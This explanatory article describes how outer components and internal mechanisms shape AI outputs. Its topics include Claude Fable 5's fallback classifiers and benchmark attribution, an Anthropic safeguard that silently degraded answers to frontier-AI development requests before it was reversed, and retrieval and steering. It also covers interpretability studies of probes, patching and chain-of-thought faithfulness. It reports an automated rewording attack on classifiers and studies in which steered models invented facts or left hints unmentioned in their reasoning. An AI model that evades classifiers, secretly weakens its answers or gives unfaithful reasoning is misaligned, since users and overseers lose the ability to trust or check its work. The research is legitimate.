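The classifier thus settles only that Fable 5 will not write the reply. The user may still get help, depending on whether the fallback model answers, refuses, or runs into filters of its own. Handing over to an older model can also reduce safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compared the model alone with the full system. The full system did worse on several measures of behavior, including willingness to help with forbidden cyberattacks, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was less well behaved than Opus 5. Anthropic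 argues that Opus 4.8 is also much less capable, so its help is less useful to an attacker. That is plausible, but the behavior scores cannot confirm it because they mostly measure willingness.

### How often the fallback happens

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement as saying that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Fallbacks were far more common on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Anthropic reports that the classifiers declined 42 percent of Fable 5's calls on the benchmark, spread over 26 percent of its attempts. For Opus 5, the figures were 5 percent of calls and 4 percent of attempts. Opus 4.8 took over from both models when the classifiers declined a call.

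These numbers are compatible, partly because most people's sessions have nothing to do with computational biology, one of FrontierBench's subjects. The unit of measurement also matters, because one attempt at a task may involve dozens of calls, and material that triggers a classifier once can trigger it again as long as it stays in the conversation.

Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as "intentionally broad", and according to the June system card, the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It later narrowed the filters for Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 review* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to step in about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. The FrontierBench figures can't test this forecast directly because they cover all of the classifiers on one set of tasks.

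### Benchmark scores with two authors

When testers leave the fallback on, a score published under one model's name partly reflects another model's work. In Anthropic's own FrontierBench runs, Fable 5 averaged 33.7 percent, Opus 5 44.4 percent and Opus 4.8 18.7 percent, but Opus 4.8 worked on about a quarter of Fable 5's attempts. If those attempts scored only as well as Opus 4.8 usually does, Fable 5 averaged about 39 percent on the rest, which is closer to Opus 5 but still below it. This correction is rough, because the flagged tasks may have been unusually easy or hard, and Fable 5 did part of the work on many of them.

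Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which allows another comparison. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reads the June system card as attributing Fable 5's slightly lower coding scores to the fallback, not to a difference in ability. It reports that 20.9 percent of attempts on another test, Terminal-Bench, triggered the fallback.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares how independent testers handled Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8 percent of tasks and counted Opus 4.8's replies as Fable 5's. The resulting score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place.

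Vals AI, another testing firm, published two results for Fable 5, one with the fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Over the firm's whole index, the två results barely differed, at 75.14 and 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent without it, and dropped from second place to 94th. The gap implies that Opus 4.8 supplied the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on about 38 percent of the questions.

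A third group, which runs a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, separated the attempts by which model handled them. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0 percent, below GPT-5.5's 24.0 percent. The testers had to look for the switches in a log because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not record them in the text of the answer.

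The blended score describes what a customer gets in Claude's apps, and the score that counts refusals as failures describes what a developer who hasn't turned on the fallback gets from the API. Neither measures the network called Fable 5 on its own. The 55.56 percent score doesn't show how much biology that network has learned, because the filter stopped it from answering many of the questions. Anyone publishing a score should report at least the share of tasks that fell back to another model and the name of that model.

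### Two refusals that look the same

A refusal can come from an outer filter or from the model's own weights, and the user often cannot tell which. In the study by Hu and colleagues, someone asked how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting. GPT-4 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Outside filtering was off, so the model itself had refused. In the same study, 38 percent of 72 reviewed refusals by the rewriter contained the words "I can't assist". In those cases, the original model had written something else, which a filter rejected.

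Anyone who wants to change a refusal needs to know whether a filter or the generator's weights caused it. If a filter caused it, the operator can raise the threshold or replace the classifier, and a more permissive generator may not help. If the weights caused it, switching off every filter will make no difference, and the operator needs another model or more training.

The obvious way to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter is to run the model without its filters. With a closed model, only the company and the testers it invites can do that. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 without outside classifiers, and Anthropic published the findings in its system card. Opus 5 partly refused to help with AI safety research in 11.1 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for Mythos 5. Those refusals must have come from the models, since there was no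 filter.

Anybody can run the test on a model with open weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, so a researcher can put a question to DeepSeek's app and then to the same model on her own computer. If the app refuses and the local copy answers, something the app added caused the refusal, perhaps a filter or standing instructions in the prompt. She has to use the same version of the model, since a smaller one trained to imitate it may behave differently, and ask the question many times, because replies vary from one run to the next.

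If both refuse, she still can't tell what caused the refusal in the app. The weights alone can produce a refusal, but a filter in the app may have blocked the question before it reached the model. As with the two assassins, the filter would then have caused the refusal, even though the model would have refused anyway. To know, she would need the app's record of which component acted, and only DeepSeek has that.

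## Components that change what the model sees or how it computes

DeepSeek's app may refuse a question because another component has added standing instructions to the prompt, with no filter involved. In that case, the model the user chose still writes the refusal.

System prompts and prompt rewriters change the text a model reads, retrieval adds documents to that text, and steering changes the model's internal calculations. Like ChatGPT's router, these components can determine an outcome only in practice.

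### Instructions the user does not see

A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the software places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's tests showed that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own app, largely dealt with the problem, and that it is working on a fix in training for later models. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so a person in distress could get a worse reply from another company's app than from claude.ai, even though the weights are the same.

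A system prompt that stays the same for every request is part of the system's design, like the pharmacy's threshold of 0.5. Some software, such as the plugins in Liu and colleagues' router, can select or edit the instructions for each request. That choice happens at run time, so it can be a decision point.

A change to a system prompt can affect a very large number of replies at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization, in violation of company policy, to direct it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

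A prompt rewriter edits the user's request. Image generators often use one to expand a few words into a detailed description, since detailed prompts tend to give better pictures. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced, among other things, racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Many users suspected that software was adding ethnic descriptions to their prompts. "Tuning" could refer to that, or it could mean that the preference came from training.

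### From a question to a handful of passages

Retrieval is the best-studied of these components. Suppose the pharmacy gives its full model a library of 40,000 passages from medicine leaflets. When the customer asks about ibuprofen, the software turns her message into a search query, and a retriever scores every passage against it. The traditional formula, BM25, counts the words that the query and passage share and gives more weight to rare ones. Newer "dense" retrievers convert both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare the lists, so they can match "blood-pressure tablets" with a passage that mentions only "antihypertensives".

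The software sorts the passages by score and keeps the best, say 50. A slower, more accurate model may sort those again. A step called packing then puts as many passages into the prompt as the length limit allows, perhaps five. If the passage with the warning about ibuprofen comes sixth, it is left out and has no effect on the answer.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of questions for which the necessary passage enters the prompt. Let a be the share of those questions that the model answers correctly, and g the share it gets right without the passage, from memory or by guessing. Then:

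accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g

If the answer depends on a document the model has never seen, such as a leaflet revised last week, then g, the chance of answering correctly without the right passage, is close to zero. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed r, the share of questions for which the retriever finds that passage. If r is 0.6 for 1,000 such questions, a model that uses the passage correctly 80 percent of the time answers 480 correctly, and a perfect model answers 600. Raising r to 0.9 with the first model gives 720, so in this example the better retriever helps more than a perfect model.

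The cap is higher when the model already knows much of the material. If g is 0.5, which is plausible for common questions about ibuprofen, a perfect model with the same weak retriever would answer 800 of the 1,000.

### Changing the retriever and keeping the model

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the retriever matters in practice by giving the same language models different search tools. It used 830 very hard factual questions and a fixed library of 100,195 documents, which included evidence for each answer that human annotators had checked. The models worked as agents that wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Each search returned five documents. In the table, recall is the share of the evidence documents that a model's searches found, and "dense" is the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

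| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with dense | Recall with BM25 | Recall with dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 16.42% | 36.89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 22.96% | 50.84% |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 56.64% | 73.24% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 61.70% | 78.98% |

With the better retriever, every model's accuracy rose by at least 14 percentage points, and the two weaker models' accuracy more than doubled. Accuracy stayed below recall in every row, as the formula would suggest, although recall and r are not the same quantity because recall here is measured over documents and r over questions.

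The table also shows that a search agent's low recall can be due to the generator as much as the retriever, which makes it hard to blame one component. With BM25, GPT-5's searches found 62 percent of the evidence and Opus 4's found 23 percent. Both models used the same search tool and library, but GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question and Opus 4 about 11 times, and each wrote its own queries.

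To save money, Chen and colleagues also gave the models only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document. By their count, at least one of the shortened documents still contained the answer for 86.5 percent of the questions. For the other 13.5 percent, or about 112 questions, no ranking of the documents could have shown the model the answer, so it would have had to infer it from other evidence or already know it.

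Small settings in a retriever can have large effects too. BM25 has two adjustable numbers that control how much it rewards repeated words and how much it penalizes long documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that switching from the previous values to ones suited to long documents raised recall by 76.8 percent and accuracy by 71.0 percent on the same benchmark. The number of results also matters. *SAGE* (2026) restricted an agent called DR Tulu to a custom search tool. With BM25, the agent's average score across four subject areas was 75.8 when the tool returned five results and 81.2 when it returned ten.

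### Finding the answer and then dropping it

An answer can fail to reach the model even when retrieval succeeds. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) examines packing retrieved text into the prompt, using HotpotQA questions that require evidence from more than one document. The prompt had room for only 160 tokens of evidence. In 27 percent of the cases where the retriever had found all the relevant documents, the packed text did not contain the answer. The model's answers exactly matched the reference in 50 percent of the cases where packing kept the answer, compared with 11 percent where it did not.

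Those two groups contain different questions, and the second group's may be harder. For a minority of the 27 percent, the prompt also contained the answer in different words. Bala's comparison of packing methods is better evidence, because it used the same questions, retrieved material and model throughout. Filling the prompt in order of relevance gave 30.6 percent exact matches. A method that also favored passages covering different parts of the question gave 35.9 percent, and one that compressed the text gave 23.3 percent. On another set of questions, a packer fit more of the relevant documents into the prompt, but the prompt did not contain the answer more often and accuracy did not improve. The model had only three billion parameters, and few products allow so little room for evidence, so packing probably matters less in most products.

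Better retrieval does not always improve a system's answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's device. A new embedding model raised its retrieval precision, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, from 0.270 to 0.396. The share of key facts in its answers stayed at about 0.125, below the 0.178 it reached without retrieval. The small generator made poor use of the passages. In terms of the formula, a was no higher than g, so raising r could not help.

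*ANN Search* (2026) studied approximate search, which saves time by comparing the query with only some of the passages. When recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, the similarity of the answers to reference answers changed by at most 1.2 percent on HotpotQA and by less on two other collections. This result is compatible with the cap on accuracy, because recall in that experiment meant agreement with an exact search, and a passage that the exact search ranked twelfth may contain the same fact as the one it ranked third. HotpotQA also draws on Wikipedia, which features heavily in language models' training data, so g is probably high. The experiment is a good reason not to use exact search, but it does not show what happens when the only document with the answer is missing.

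### Steering

Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the calculation. A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. To steer the model, the operator adds another list, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. If h is (0.4, 1.2, −0.3), v is (1, 0, −1) and α is 0.5, the next layer receives (0.9, 1.2, −0.8). Real lists contain thousands of numbers. One common way to find v is to average the activations on texts that have some property, such as politeness, and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Adding v then tends to make the output more polite, and subtracting it tends to make the output less polite.

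Developers use steering in research. For example, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from internal signs that it was aware of being graded, and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The operator can switch steering on for one request and off for the next. Someone who inspected the full prompt and the stored weights would see no sign of it.

### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

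Anthropic announced a safeguard of this kind in a public product on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5. In the launch post, it described the filters that hand requests to Opus 4.8 and promised to tell users whenever that happened. It described another safeguard only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. This one was for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training on many machines at once, or designing AI chips.

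Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher, reproduces the original. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. The safeguards would instead "limit effectiveness" through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often added to the model for that purpose, and leaves the rest unchanged, so an operator can load the small set for selected requests. Anthropic did not specify which method it used for which request. In the revised card, it confirms only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

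Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It said it had them because its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and because it worried about speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar protections.

The intervention was not visible in the output because Fable 5 still answered under its own name and without a notice. An engineer whose training code ran slowly after Fable 5 worked on it would have seen the kind of mediocre answer that every model sometimes gives. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without safeguards.

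In the terms of the pharmacy example, Fable 5 was the output site for these requests. The component that detected frontier development was a decision point whenever the unaltered model would have given a better answer. It determined how good the answer could be, while the generator produced the wording.

### What the critics objected to

Objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some objected to the restriction itself. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" for people using AI against Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly.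 Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a company that really wanted to slow AI's self-improvement would bar itself from using the leading model for that work and let others use it.

The other objection was to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic could use visible filters, even sensitive ones, and asked why it had not used one here. He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. The researcher who reproduced the passage found that friends working on AI safety had the same problem, because much of their work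 resembles frontier development and none of them could tell whether it would trigger the safeguard.

A person can accept some of these objections and reject others. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even for partly competitive reasons, but calls the original policy "a serious mistake".

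### Anthropic's reason, and the reversal

Anthropic quickly backed down and agreed to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it already did with hacking and biology requests. Goldman reported the change on 10 June, the day after the release, and Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

Anthropic also explained why it had originally made the safeguard invisible, in a statement to developers that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. According to the statement, an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which had let the company release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

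The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who wants to get past a visible filter can reword a request, see whether the notice appears, and try again. The UK's AI Security Institute had published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that works this way. To withstand it, a filter has to catch looser rewordings of the forbidden request, so it risks catching harmless requests too. If the filter only makes the answer slightly worse, the attacker doesn't know which wording succeeded, and the filter can be narrower.

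The argument has two weaknesses. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not use the same method against cyberattacks, where evasion seems to matter more. One possible answer is that a silently weakened reply can itself do harm, for example if it leads a hospital to believe that its software has no security holes. That answer also counts against using the method on AI researchers, some of whom work on safety.

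Outsiders also could not check the claim of few false positives. Users had complained when they saw Anthropic's earlier filters block harmless requests, and according to the same post, those complaints made the filters more precise. Users could not complain about false positives they could not see, so Anthropic would have had to find its own errors, with less pressure to do so.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the reversal might cause more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, but did not give a rate. One reader of the post on silent safeguards reported that he had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the work was good and that he would not have detected the switch without the notice.

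An honest user is probably still better off seeing a notice than getting a silently weakened answer. A researcher who sees the notice can reword the request or take it to another company's model. Without it, she may spend a week looking for an error in her own work. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

### What an outsider could have inferred

The effect of Grok's altered prompt was easy to notice because the same political topic appeared in replies to unrelated posts. Anyone who read a few dozen replies could conclude that something common to all of them had changed, but not that it was the prompt. New training or a steering vector might have produced the same replies, and only xAI could say that the change was unauthorized. Similarly, Gemini's pictures showed an obvious general preference, but not whether it came from a prompt rewriter or the model's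 weights.

Retrieval is sometimes more visible to an outsider. If the assistant cites its sources, the customer knows some of the passages that entered the prompt. She does not know which passages ranked sixth or lower, so she cannot tell whether a warning missing from the answer was absent from the library, ranked too low, dropped when the passages were packed into the prompt, or present in the prompt but not used by the model.

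Fable 5's answers provided the least evidence of its safeguard. A weak reply about distributed training could have come from the safeguard, the difficulty of the task, or chance. Many replies would have been more informative, but only with a baseline for comparison. Suppose the unaltered model solved 80 percent of a set of tasks and the weakened one solved 65 percent. A tester would need about 140 attempts with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. No outsider had a version of Fable 5 known to be unaltered, and tasks from a neighboring field might have been a poor baseline because they could have been easier or harder. The critics knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

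## Where a decision is settled inside the model

A steering vector can change an answer because a language model computes each word in many steps, and a change at one step carries through to the next. A single network therefore raises the same question as the pharmacy's four stages, since an earlier step may already have determined the word that the last step produces.

The network's internal state for each token consists of the activations passed from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to them. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from the states of earlier tokens, so something the network computed while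 processing the question can influence a word it produces much later.

An outcome can thus become fixed at an early layer or at an early point in the text. No layer settles the outcome by the structural test, however, because a later layer could always cancel what earlier layers added, so every token stays reachable until the software draws one. That leaves only the test of practice, which here means checking whether the later layers, with their actual weights, change the result.

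### Reading a layer before the last one

The logit lens is the simplest way to look inside the model. Researchers take the state after an intermediate layer, such as layer 20 of 40, multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final state, and see which tokens score highest. This works well in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the network stores information in a format that does not match the matrix.

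Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a corrected version for Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the state alters the final state at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand ordinary texts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the readout of a state h is:

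scores = W × J × h

W is the unembedding matrix, and the logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

When Opus 4.5 had to complete the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would compute them. If the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, then 21 first ranked top in the readout at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

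An older method, the tuned lens, fits a separate conversion for each layer by training it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate results and show the answer too soon. Anyone who used it to find where a decision is settled would probably pick too early a layer, because the training rewards any clue to the output, even before the network has computed it.

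### Training a classifier on the states

A linear probe has the same weakness. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, for example to predict whether the model will refuse a request. The probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. If it predicts well on new examples, the state contains information about the refusal that a weighted sum can extract.

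A probe's accuracy on its training examples proves very little. A state may contain thousands of numbers, and when these outnumber the examples, a probe can usually separate any two groups, even random ones. Frank (2026) reports in *How Alignment Routes* that probes for politically sensitive prompts reached 100 percent accuracy, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. Frank then tested both kinds on a category of prompts left out of training. The real probes kept 91 to 100 percent accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

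Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

### Swapping states between two runs

Activation patching copies a state from one run of the network into another. This is like overwriting one component's decision in a pipeline, except that the state is a list of numbers.

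Take two prompts that differ in one word: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with Oakland. The right answers are Austin and Sacramento. To measure which one the network favors, subtract Sacramento's score from Austin's and call the difference D. Suppose D is +4 in the Dallas run and −3 in the Oakland run. Now run the Oakland prompt again, but at one layer and one word replace the state with the state from the Dallas run. The rest of the network carries on as usual. The normalized effect of the patch is:

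effect = (D patched − D Oakland) / (D Dallas − D Oakland)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means this state alone fully restored the Dallas answer. If D rises from −3 to +0.5, the effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5. The table gives invented results for three layers of a 30-layer network.

| Layer | D after patching the city's name | Effect | D after patching the last word | Effect |
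|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.90 | 0.99 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | +0.50 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| 25 | −2.65 | 0.05 | +3.65 | 0.95 |

At layer 5, everything that distinguishes the two runs is still at the city's name. By layer 25, the network has moved this information to the last word, where it will produce the answer, and changing the state at the city's name no longer affects the answer. At layer 15, the effects of changing the state at each of these two words add up to only 0.8. Some of the information may be at other words, or the two states may work only in combination.

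The result depends on the second prompt. A patch from a run about Oakland can only show where the network handles the difference between the two cities. Because both prompts ask for a capital, the experiment cannot find the components that make the answer a capital.

### Rhymes and default refusals in Claude

The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. They used the substitute to trace which features activated which others on the way to an answer, then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the real model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model completed the Dallas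 prompt with Sacramento.

In a poetry experiment, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word. Making the same change at any other word of the line had no effect. So the features active at the line break largely determined a word that the model wrote several words later.

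Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with a line about a soldier marching into the night. The readout showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model ended the next line with "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the internal state, the model wrote "morning light", so the planned ending had also influenced the word before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several other language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

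Haiku also has a default refusal, similar to a fail-closed gateway. According to Lindsey and colleagues, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active for questions in general, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but refuses one about an invented person. This suggests how some invented answers arise. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, the name can still switch off the refusal, and the model guesses.

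These are selected cases. The tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the researchers found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The 2026 study has larger samples, including 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs requires identifying the spider. Replacing an intermediate such as "spider" with "ant" produced the matching answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This replacement took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer directly, which suggests that the network computes "spider" before "eight".

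Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models in both papers. Anthropic invited the outside responses collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In that collection, Neel Nanda, who leads work on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the main claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was less convinced of the finer details and expects the lens to produce many false positives.

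### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models often lean strongly toward one answer before they start writing it. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something will probably read the chain of thought first, because the decision appears to happen there.

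In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether it would call a tool. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen tool case above a randomly chosen case without a tool. Guessing gives 0.5. Just before the first word of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets. It dropped shortly after the reasoning began and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80 percent of the time.

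To test whether the early signal influenced the choice, the researchers built a steering vector from the states before tool calls and before replies without tool calls. They added the vector to induce tool calls or subtracted it to suppress them, using 100 new questions for each combination. The table shows how often the choice changed at the greatest strength they tried.

| Model and test | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
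|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect was specific. But it was far from complete, since on When2Call GLM's choice stayed the same in most cases, even though the probe could decode that choice very well.

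The reasoning usually changed to fit the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model treated the volume control as a play command and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes by type. Where both agreed that Qwen3-4B had been steered into a tool call on When2Call, the model invented a fact or intention to support the call in 53 of 58 passages, and acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it in the other five.

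Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions. They tested five models on four tasks. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and none was trained specifically for long reasoning. The probes predicted the model's final answer from its last state before the reasoning.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
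| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is a social act acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The anachronism results suggest that the probes detect more than the correct answer, which a competent model will reach by any route. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13 percent of those questions wrong, yet the probe's AUC was 1.000 after rounding, so the probe must have predicted the model's mistakes as well.

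Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. Some steered models then made up facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others gave correct premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues regard the second pattern as evidence that the answer does not always depend on the written reasoning, since the reasoning supported the opposite answer.

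Neither experiment quite shows that the choice was final before the reasoning began. Both teams added the vector at every word the model wrote, including the answer, so it may have changed the answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. The results from Esakkiraja and colleagues raise another doubt. The same steering changed 26 to 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's choices when the model reasoned, but only 18 to 29 percent when it answered without reasoning. If the reasoning played no part in the choice, it should have made no difference. Reasoning gave the vector more words to act on, but one bad sentence may also have led to the next.

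### When the written reasoning changes the answer

Reasoning matters most clearly on the logic task in the second table, where Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4 percent of questions correctly without a chain of thought and 89.6 percent with one. The early probes were also weakest on this task, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer while writing. On the anachronism task, where probes were almost perfect, reasoning helped some models, made no difference to one and made another worse.

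They also replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20 percent of the answers. In another test, they inserted a mistake so that the reasoning pointed to the wrong answer. On the anachronism task, this changed more than half of the answers in every model.

The two results are compatible, even though the same models followed somebody else's reasoning without needing their own. Reasoning text can change the answer, but it rarely does unless someone tampers with it, because in an ordinary run the model writes reasoning that agrees with its early leaning. This matters for products in which outside text enters the context, because a misleading document might change the answer when the model's own reasoning would not.

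Reasoning can matter more in longer tasks. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word-like contents from Sonnet 4.5's middle layers and gave it school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They think the written steps replaced results that the network would otherwise have to hold internally. In the one specialized reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes could partly predict the answers, but steering hardly changed them. Current commercial models have much more reasoning training than the small models in these experiments, so the high AUCs may not carry over to them.

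Some steps in a chain of thought may contribute to the answer while others are decorative. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) distinguished the two by putting an error into a step, steering the model either to take that step into account or to disregard it, and checking whether the answer changed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues patched states from a chain of thought into another run and found that they could yield the correct answer even when the chain itself had ended in a wrong one.

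A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), whose results Cox and colleagues summarize, planted hints in test questions and found that reasoning models mentioned using them in fewer than 20 percent of cases. The reasoning text an operator stores may therefore not include the reason for the model's answer.

### From recognizing a topic to refusing it

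*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) proposes that a model first detects a sensitive topic, then links it to a policy, and then writes a reply that follows the policy. This would be a division inside the weights like the one between an outer filter's classifier and its action. The researchers present this as an inference from their results, since they did not observe the circuit.

Recognizing a sensitive topic does not by itself determine how a model replies. Frank compared four models on topics that are politically sensitive in China, using 128 human-reviewed replies in Chinese. Probes detected the sensitive prompts with 94 to 99 percent accuracy in every model. Yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of its replies, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent, and Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59 percent.

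Frank then searched three models for the parts that link recognition to refusal. In Qwen3-8B, he started with all 1,152 attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between words. The signal for a sensitive topic formed at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one head, which Frank calls a gate, concentrated on the sensitive word, but on punctuation in matched harmless prompts. Later heads, which he calls amplifiers, then strengthened the tendency to refuse. He also found a gate followed by amplifiers in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, at different layers.

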